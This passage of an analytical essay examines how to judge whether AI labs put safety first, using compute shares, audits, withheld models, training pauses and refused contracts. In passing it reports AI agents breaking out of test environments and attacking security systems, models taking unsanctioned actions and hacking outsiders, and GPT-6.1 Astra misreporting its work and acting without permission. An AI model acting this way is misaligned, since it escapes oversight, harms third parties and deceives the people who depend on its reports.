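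Anthropic called this a conservative estimate, according to IT之家's Chinese-language news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company left out work that improved both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous use. It added that the share is a poor guide to total safety effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

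A figure from a single week can also mislead, because safety's share depends on what else is running. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute and the rest of R&D uses 94, including 40 for one big training run. If that run had ended a week earlier and its chips had gone to customers, safety's share would have been 6 units out of 60, or 10% instead of 6%, with no more safety work done. A company that chooses the week after seeing the data could pick a flattering one, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

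News reports disagree about what the 12% figure in the same disclosure means. EconoTimes reads it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 reads it as safety's share within AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's 6% share of Anthropic's R&D overall. This section uses only the 6% figure because the meaning of the 12% is unclear.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The company also announced a pause in some training, and says it won't bill customers for the extra cost of monitoring.

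Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% can't be compared directly, and a single company could truthfully report both. Anthropic's figure is for safety research and excludes its classifiers, while OpenAI's is for monitoring and excludes research. Anthropic also divided by all its R&D compute, whereas OpenAI divided by the compute of the monitored work and gave no figure for how much work that is. If the monitored work uses a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring adds 2 units to every 100 and takes about 2% of the new total. If it uses half, monitoring adds 10 units and takes about 9%.

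The monitoring is a real expense, but it is weak evidence of whether a leader puts the common good ahead of winning, because after the Hugging Face break-in a leader who feared only lawsuits and lost customers might well have paid for it too.

### The 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Because the pledge covered only compute secured "to date", its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added capacity. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time and its capacity then doubled every year, the pledge would reserve 20 units, which would be 2.5% of the 800 units it had after three years. "Over four years" is ambiguous. It could mean 20 units running throughout, or one year's use of 20 units spread over four, which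 is 5 units at a time.

The team that was supposed to get this compute lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

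OpenAI does not appear to have published usage figures for the team, so outsiders can't work out how far short the company fell. Demand for ChatGPT had made chips scarce throughout the company. That partly explains the refusals but doesn't entirely excuse them, because reserving computing power only matters when it is scarce.

### Staff and money

No frontier company appears to publish an audited figure for how many people work on safety or how much it spends on them. Outsiders have learned about headcount mostly from former employees. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was one person's count, based on his own judgment of whom to include.

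Securities filings need not show how much a company spends on safety, even though executives face penalties for misleading investors. American accounting rules require companies to disclose R&D spending but don't require a separate line for safety. Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the most important financial figures as those for fundraising ($141 billion), cash in hand ($131 billion) and compute commitments (roughly $800 billion), with no safety budget among them. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, as even a public-spirited company might when addressing investors.

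Even a reliable headcount would now be a weaker measure of the effort going into safety than it used to be. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. A hypothetical company might have 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, and agents that work as many hours as another 6,000 people. If each safety employee directs agents doing the work of three people, safety gets the labour of 400 people out of 7,000, or 6%. If each directs agents doing the work of twelve, it gets the labour of 1,300, or 19%. Safety has 10% of the staff in both cases, and the number of agents each team can run depends on compute.

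Without internal data, some people have counted publications instead. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share classed as safety work rose over time at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which Finke had not expected.

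Commenters raised good objections to the count. One pointed out that it seemed to have missed many safety posts that Anthropic publishes on a separate alignment site. Another noted that DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, and that companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build better models. A company can therefore raise its safety share by publishing less of its other research. Finke said the exercise measured something accurately, but that its connection to what he wanted to know was doubtful.

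### A percentage of what?

Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D compute. Safety research would get 3% of the company's total compute if R&D takes half of it, and 4.4% if R&D takes 73%. Gan finds that, in one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, though some of that may not be R&D.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of what a full disclosure might look like. Its made-up company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19% for serving customers, another 2% for serving customers whose use feeds back into training, 4% for R&D without a significant effect on capabilities, and 4% for safeguard classifiers. The remaining 7% is idle. If all of the non-capabilities R&D is safety research, the company can describe its safety effort in at least four ways.

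| What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4% |
| Research only | All R&D | 5.9% |
| Research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Research and safeguard classifiers | All R&D plus the classifiers | 11.1% |

A company could honestly report any of the four, but it would publish the last if it wanted to look good, and a critic would quote the first.

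Growth also makes safety's share of computing power harder to interpret. Suppose a company's research compute doubles from 100 to 200 units while safety's share falls from 8% to 6%. The share has fallen by a quarter, but safety research has grown by 50%, from 8 units to 12. Which measure is better depends on what safety research is for. If the aim is to solve a fixed set of scientific problems, 12 units will solve them faster than 8. If the danger grows with the amount of capability research, safety has not kept up, because the rest of R&D went from 92 units to 188.

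Safety's share of the extra compute is more informative than its share of either total. Safety got 4 of the 100 new units, which reflects what the company's leaders chose to do with the chips they had just acquired. The average share of 6% still partly reflects decisions made when the company was smaller. Anthropic has published figures for only one week, so nobody can calculate safety's share of new compute for it yet.

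### What counts as safety work

Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm nobody asked for, and also much easier to sell. OpenAI could have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra for either reason. If a company counted all such work as safety, it could report a large share without giving up any profit, but counting none would leave out some of its most useful safety work.

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested whether progress on safety benchmarks was distinct from progress in general ability. They combined many models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single score and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Several correlated very closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness. A company could improve on these just by training a bigger model and then present the improvement as a safety advance, which the paper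 calls safetywashing. Other benchmarks did not correlate closely with general ability, and on one about knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to score worse. Ren and colleagues studied test results rather than budgets, but a safety budget has the same weakness if it counts any project with a safety benchmark attached.

A stricter approach is to count only work that does little for capabilities. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for laws or voluntary agreements that limit compute to slow AI down. Limiting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even when companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these conditions, but Westover and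 Sheffield reject that mainly because it would leave no compute for improving safety or for giving the public access to models. Their definition therefore exempts, among other things, what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development.

Westover and Sheffield's scheme was designed to slow AI down, and it fits less well as a measure of what leaders want. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as harmless. That makes sense for limiting the pace of progress, but for judging leaders' priorities the two mistakes are equally bad. The rule would also penalise a company that builds safety into its main training process instead of keeping it in a separate department. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. Such work has little effect on the pace of progress, but a piece of theory or a well-designed test may be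 the most valuable safety work a company does all year. Finally, the exempt category includes product development, so its size gives only an upper limit on the amount of narrow safety work.

### How an auditor would check the figures

Dean and Larsen's proposal has four steps.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. The entry for an R&D job lists its owner, the type of chip it used, when it ran, its code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For customers' use, the log records the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text is later used in training. It also includes transcripts, except for customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep.

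Next the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, since newer chips do more computation per hour. It uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job as capabilities or non-capabilities, and estimates how much of its compute is idle. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic's 6% also left out mixed work, so the two approaches are fairly similar on this point.

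The third step is to publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with the method, the known discrepancies and an estimated error rate. The report would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute labelled non-capabilities were really used for capabilities work, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. A reader would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from a description written by the company.

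To discourage lying, Dean and Larsen want the report to appear where a false statement has legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor has to check both that the visible compute is doing what the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Even a perfect log of one data centre would miss a secret training run in another. Outside estimates could help find hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each use. Those totals combine research, training and service to customers,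 so they can't help check what the visible compute is doing.

Dean and Larsen think that, with extra measures, auditors could limit error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. In their summary of the auditing scheme, they don't specify what this is a percentage of, and the audit's usefulness for measuring safety effort depends on the answer. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D and 4% for non-capabilities R&D. An error of 6% of total compute would be larger than the entire non-capabilities share, while an error of 6% of that share would be small.

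| If the error is 6% of ... | Size of the error, in points of total compute | What the reported 4% could really be |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 | 0% to 10% |
| Capabilities R&D | 3.8 | 0.2% to 7.8% |
| Non-capabilities R&D itself | 0.24 | 3.8% to 4.2% |

In the first two cases the audit could not show whether a company takes safety research seriously or does almost none. Even so, it could be good enough for its intended purpose. If a company claimed to have cut capabilities R&D from 64% of its compute to 19%, an error of 6 points couldn't hide whether it had made that 45-point cut. A cheating company would also have a reason to pass off capabilities work as something else, so the true safety figure would more likely be below 4% than above it.

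Larsen and Dean introduced the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, where they say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". They also expect that once a number matters, employees will find reasons, without lying, to classify borderline projects in the convenient way, and that leaders may never hear about it.

An auditor with extensive access to a company's internal information may still be unable to publish all the evidence it sees. METR, an independent evaluator, had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was able to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had secured the right to tell readers about these redactions. The percentage of computing power used for safety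 reveals less than the evidence in such a report, so a company would have a weaker excuse for withholding it. Descriptions of individual research projects could reveal more, so the excuse for withholding them would be stronger.

### More is not always better

A higher safety share does not always mean a more public-spirited leader, which makes these measurements harder to use. Gan's model suggests that the best share depends on circumstances unrelated to motives. People who propose a minimum share often seem to assume that a higher share always reflects better motives. Gan mentions a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for companies to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, although the two definitions differ.

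The model has one AI company. In the starting scenario, the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and reaches AI better than top human experts after 18 months. A regulator wants to minimise the probability that humans lose control of AI on the way there, while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each advance arrives. Unlike Gan's model of three racing labs, this one has no competitors, and the limit on delay stands in for them.

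Extra computing power for safety has to come from computing power used to serve customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research slows progress. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means people live longer with each dangerous model and wait longer for whatever the finished technology will offer.

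Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on whether chips used for research can later serve customers. If they can, customers' share of compute rises from 45% to 95% when the research is finished. Customers then lose a lot from delay, so they should give up compute now. If the chips can't be reused, customers' share stays at 45%, they lose little by waiting, and capability research should give up compute too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers' later share is 63.5%. It also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, because slowing the research then does less harm than taking compute from customers, whether or not the chips can be reused.

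Ranking companies by safety's share of compute gives no credit for slowing capability research. Two hypothetical companies both start from Gan's split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The first moves 10 points from customers to safety, ending at 50/15/35. The second moves 20 points from capability research to customers, ending at 30/5/65. In Gan's scenario, the speed of progress varies with the square root of research compute, so the second company slows to √(30/50), or about 77%, of its former speed, while the first doesn't slow at all. The ranking would still put the first company far ahead, at 15% against 5%.

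That could be the wrong way round. Gan notes that when much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, for example because researchers elsewhere are doing the work, extra safety compute helps relatively little and slowing down helps more. A leader who cared only about the public might choose the second company's split if they believed this, but would choose something closer to the first company's if they believed that safety research was mainly short of chips.

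In the model, extra safety compute greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. If customers give up services worth about two months of the 18, and the company spends the compute early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. The starting risks are assumptions, as in Gan's racing model, so these results don't show how much a real company should spend. But they make it hard to justify a very low share by claiming that safety compute is useless, unless one rejects the model's assumptions about how safety research works.

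### Following one company over time

Most of these problems are worse when comparing companies than when following one company over time. If a company keeps the same definition and auditor, the errors in its figures should be roughly constant and will partly cancel when an outsider looks at changes. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or its own use. Changes in the split therefore mostly reflect the company's decisions.

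Compute allocations would be most informative when compute is short or the company is falling behind. When compute is plentiful, a leader can expand safety research without taking compute from other teams. If a data centre opens six months late, or a rival releases a much better model, the company has to cut something, and its logs would show whether it cut safety research first. Protecting safety research while losing customers would be better evidence of a leader's priorities than years of a steady 6% share, because the leader would be giving up compute that could help the company compete.

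Gan finds that when customers fund the extra safety compute, the company should normally use it early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. Under those conditions, the best plan has safety compute falling relative to customers' compute over time. An outsider who saw only the decline might accuse the leader of losing interest in safety. Publishing the plan in advance would help outsiders distinguish the two cases, since a leader who had lost interest could invent the same explanation afterwards.

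A series of this kind would not measure the quality of the research. A thousand chips used for pointless evaluations would look the same in the log as a thousand used to find out why a model deceives people. The series also would not separate a leader's concern for the public from the leader's beliefs about the danger.

Safety's share of a company's resources could help show how much competition affects its leaders' choices. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down. If they did and safety's share barely moved, competition could no longer be the main explanation for how low that share had been.

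## Holding back releases, pausing training and refusing contracts

Companies rarely publish how they divide their chips, but they often announce when they hold something back. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a finished model and paused some training, and Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon. These decisions all seem to have lost the companies money or time, so each company's admirers cite its decisions as proof that its leaders mean what they say.

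A decision to hold back a release, pause training or refuse a contract would be good evidence that a company's leaders put the common good ahead of winning if it met four conditions. First, outsiders can measure the loss, so they don't have to take the company's word for it. Second, a rival can profit from the decision, because giving up sales that nobody else can take doesn't put winning at risk. Third, no law or official compels the decision. Fourth, the restraint lasts, because a company can recover from a short delay and a leader who wants publicity gets it on the first day.

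### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people could use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. The delay lost OpenAI almost no revenue because it had no product to sell. Critics accused it of seeking publicity, and the decision did attract a lot of attention. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the danger had been exaggerated or that the precaution had worked.

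Anthropic quietly held back its first Claude model. It had a version in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but did not release one to the public until March 2023. It later said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. CSET's 2023 brief, which includes a case study on how companies develop and release language models, treats the delay as a costly signal.

Anthropic may have lost an enormous amount of business by holding Claude back, because ChatGPT became the product most people associate with AI. But nobody knows how well Claude would have sold, and Anthropic was young and might not have been ready to serve millions of people. Anthropic also stopped holding Claude back soon after ChatGPT appeared, though a sincere leader would have done the same, since waiting could no longer prevent a race that had already started.

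### Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that only a consortium of technology companies, Project Glasswing, would get access. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, said the whole programme covered about 50 organisations and included $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

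On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The release was still consistent with Anthropic's April statement, quoted by WaveSpeed, that its "eventual goal" was for users to deploy models of this class safely.

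Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos off the general market for four months, in a post quoted by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. He gave no figure in dollars. Anthropic's later comparison with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, allows a rough check. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Anthropic therefore had about eight months before this rival caught up on that skill, and it held Mythos back for roughly half of them. But another rival may have caught up sooner, and a lead in hacking is not the same as a lead in sales. The $100 million in credits also overstates Anthropic's expense, because credits for its own service cost it less than their face value and introduce large customers to the product.

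A selfish leader could have had several reasons to delay the release. Attacks carried out with Claude could have led to lawsuits. If chips were scarce, serving 50 organisations was easier than serving everyone. The safeguards were unfinished, and the announcement was good publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had never before published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for a model it wasn't selling. Keeping the model secret would have prevented misuse just as well, but it would not have warned anyone to fix their software.

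Anthropic has kept part of the restriction. It offers the Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. This was still true of the later Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The restriction probably loses Anthropic much less than it did in the spring, because most customers can buy Fable 5.

### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million. Officials had also threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which could drive away other customers who did business with the Pentagon. They carried out the threat, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced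 its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

This case comes closest to having all four features. The contract's maximum value was public, a rival was ready to take the work, and the government was pushing Anthropic to make the sale. The refusal is also unusually easy to attribute to one person, because Amodei announced it in his own name. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes investors who complained that he ignored experienced technology executives even over threats as serious as this conflict. One investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. These investors evidently did not think he was just making a clever publicity move.

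A self-interested leader might still have refused. Anthropic hires people who care how others use AI, and some of them might have left if the company had agreed. Amodei also argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a supplier would share the blame when they failed. After the refusal, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. But the threat was explicit, and the popularity was hard to predict. The evidence a decision gives about a leader's motives depends on the losses and rewards the leader expected, so Claude's later popularity doesn't show that the refusal was selfish.

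The refusal is stronger evidence that Anthropic's leaders would give up money and government favour than that they would give up ground in the race. Anthropic lost a customer without slowing its research, so a leader determined to build the best model first could have accepted the loss fairly easily. A test of persistence is whether Anthropic keeps both limits in its later government work. By June it was already deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios.

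### Two training pauses

On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its agents' break-in, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding safety tests and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

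On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra went to its first customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI had raised the alarm about it.

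It is not clear how much work stopped. OpenAI wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training", while the journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported a pause in "much of its model development". OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. It didn't say who made the decision, but Altman defended it on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety.

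Self-interest explains most of this. A company whose agents have just escaped from a test environment has to repair that environment, whatever its leaders care about. The repairs protect OpenAI's own systems, and the extra training produced a better product. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Businesses would pay for that improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in would worry investors.

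Other details fit a public-spirited leader somewhat better. When OpenAI began moving work to its more secure systems, it put safety and alignment research first. Outsiders would like to see this kind of choice about scarce resources in compute records, though OpenAI may also have needed that research to get Astra ready for sale. OpenAI also accepted a burden that continued after the launch. It warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and create more friction than it ultimately intended.

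A rival also seemed able to benefit from the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's position, repeated days earlier, that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic's models had also raised concerns. The UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two actions involved an OpenAI model.

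Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the start of September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. If so, the pause was probably under way, or had just ended, when Anthropic was telling the public that it had no need to slow down. Anyone comparing the companies in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI had shown restraint. Anthropic also revealed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That figure is easier to interpret than "great cost", because a product team that loses engineers ships less.

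Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed them but asked the companies to act before the next loss of control. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow development. If they are right, the pauses may reflect the wishes of staff more than those of the chief executives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the public needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

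### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, although some reports called this a delay. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI made the decision after researchers raised concerns during testing, and that it would concentrate on making later, more capable models safer.

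OpenAI had new models to sell in the meantime, which made the loss smaller. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before. But Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. A company in that position would find it hard to discard a finished model that is better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks alone.

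The main reason not to read much into the decision is that customers would have hated the model's faults. Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had got worse in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives the same two reasons for the decision.

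Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, was dangerous because it was very good at what users might ask of it. Many customers would have paid for it, and strangers whose software they attacked would have suffered. A leader who cares only about winning has much less reason to withhold such a model than to withhold a model that annoys its own buyers. On this point, the Mythos restriction is better evidence of concern for the public than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI gave up its model altogether and Anthropic only waited.

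### When the government decides

In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, the restricted model it had launched alongside Fable 5. Anthropic later restored it for some American organisations with the government's approval. 凤凰网 reports that investors thought Amodei was not taking advice on threats to the company, including the Commerce Department's limits on its most advanced models.

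In April Anthropic had chosen to withhold a model, but this time these controls forced it to. An outsider who recorded only which models were on sale would have seen it withholding a dangerous model both times. Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. Trying to restore access doesn't count against its leaders, because they had already decided that it was safe to give vetted partners the model.

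The controls make later voluntary restraint harder to interpret. Once a government has shown that it will take a model off the market, a company that discovers a dangerous capability may hold back because it expects an order or hopes to avoid one. OpenAI announced its training pause after the restrictions on Anthropic became public. Nothing shows that fear of a similar order influenced OpenAI, but restraint involves "no legal compulsion" only if the company didn't expect to be compelled, and outsiders can't see what its lawyers expect.

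### Amodei's nine sacrifices

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. As evidence he linked to his X post of 21 October, which replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The post lists nine decisions from the previous year that Amodei says were good for safety and commercially costly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them. Outsiders can check some parts of the list much better than others.

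| Decision | What outsiders can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 and other state AI laws | Public statements and the laws themselves | How much political goodwill it lost |
| Strict biological safeguards | Which questions the models refuse | How many customers left because of them |
| Holding back Mythos-class models until June | The release dates | When the models were ready, and the sales lost |
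| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | The text | Whether it lost anything |
| The clash with the Pentagon | The contract's ceiling and the government's response | How many other customers left |
| Supporting export controls | Public statements | Whether it lost more than it gained from weaker Chinese rivals |
| Not selling to companies controlled from China | The policy | The sales lost |
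| Publishing long reports and model cards | The documents | The staff time, and any harm from what they admit |
| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | The transfer, through securities filings | What the shares will be worth |

Outsiders can confirm that almost all of these actions happened, but can estimate the cost of only two or three. The stock contribution has the most measurable cost, and no rival or regulator seems to have forced it. However, a leader could give away a great deal of stock and still develop AI as fast as possible, so the contribution is evidence against greed but not against a desire to be first.

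Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are and that rivals sometimes cite them to sell their own models. Researchers could measure this burden better than anyone has so far by sending the same few hundred harmless biology questions to every frontier company's models and counting the refusals. If Anthropic's models refused ten times as many as a competitor's, the safeguards would clearly be making its product worse for paying customers. A badly built filter also refuses harmless questions, so the result would need careful interpretation.

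Support for export controls is weak evidence, since the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. It is a little stronger because, as Mowshowitz observes, Anthropic has kept supporting them while OpenAI has stopped. He agrees that the nine decisions came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he believes that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons, some of them not obvious to the public. If he is right, some of the decisions were not sacrifices, however costly they were, and outsiders don't know which. Amodei concedes that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each one.

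### The other list

Calvin had also compiled nine items, which point the other way. They include deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weakening of the company's promises to pause. Amodei replied that the purchases and research were ordinary business and began before his public call to slow frontier AI development. He defended the changed promises as necessary flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled three of the items better and took responsibility for them. One was a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

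Amodei says his list far outweighs Calvin's, but neither man gives any weights. A $500 billion purchase is bigger than a $200 million contract, yet a public-spirited leader would be right to make it if he believed that a careful company must stay in front. Calvin's largest items therefore can't settle the question of motives, and Amodei's can't for the same reason. Each man also picked his items after the fact, knowing what he wanted to show. It would be more informative to list every conflict between safety and commercial advantage in a year and count how often the company chose each. In February, Amodei admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

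*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) makes a different criticism, which would hold even if every item on Amodei's list were a real sacrifice. AI leaders admit a sizeable chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. So8res does not claim to know whether that excuse is good enough. But he argues that anyone who relies on it has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the race, and he thinks Anthropic's conduct falls well short of that.

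This objection cleverly avoids the problem that outsiders don't know what leaders believe, by using leaders' own statements as the measure. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and four months without general sales of one model seems very little next to that danger. But a leader who expects competitors to carry on may think that Anthropic's restraint would remove hardly any of it. The objection is much stronger when leaders fail to take easy steps that might change the whole race, such as telling the public plainly how bad the danger is. So8res complains that Amodei changed the subject when the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans.

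### Restraint that nobody sees

All of these cases became public because a company announced them or somebody reported them, so they are a biased sample of what companies hold back.

A company that quietly abandons a dangerous project usually leaves nothing for outsiders to find. 凤凰网 describes an episode that surfaced only years later. When Amodei was at OpenAI, before it began training GPT-3, his safety team feared that the model might reach AGI. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. This was a serious step for a small organisation, and it earned him no public credit at the time. Acts like this are better evidence than announced ones because they bring no reputational benefit. But outsiders mostly hear about them from participants, who choose which stories to tell.

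Announced restraint, by contrast, earns goodwill, which makes it weaker evidence in the threshold model. Counting only announced cases also distorts comparisons between leaders, and adding more announced cases would not correct this. Suppose one leader shows restraint ten times in a year and announces two of those cases, while another shows restraint three times and announces all three. The public sees only the announced cases and ranks the second leader higher.

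The public also doesn't see the occasions when a company considered holding back and went ahead. Three delays in a year show more restraint if the company had four serious safety scares than if it had thirty. OpenAI has disclosed a little about this. It deployed its first model with "High" cyber capability, the level below "critical", in February 2026, and says it strengthened the safeguards with each launch after that. A fair assessment of how OpenAI responds to danger would count those launches as well as the pause over Astra. The launches may have been responsible, but leaving them out makes restraint look like the company's normal response.

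The size of a company's lead also matters, because a company that is far ahead loses less money by waiting than one that is just in front. Two hypothetical companies each earn 100 a month when their best model is level with the competition, 110 when it is ahead and 70 when it is behind. The first has a new, unreleased model that is six months ahead, and the second has one that is one month ahead. Both wait four months to release it while their rivals keep improving their models.

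| | Earnings over four months if it releases at once | Earnings over four months if it waits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
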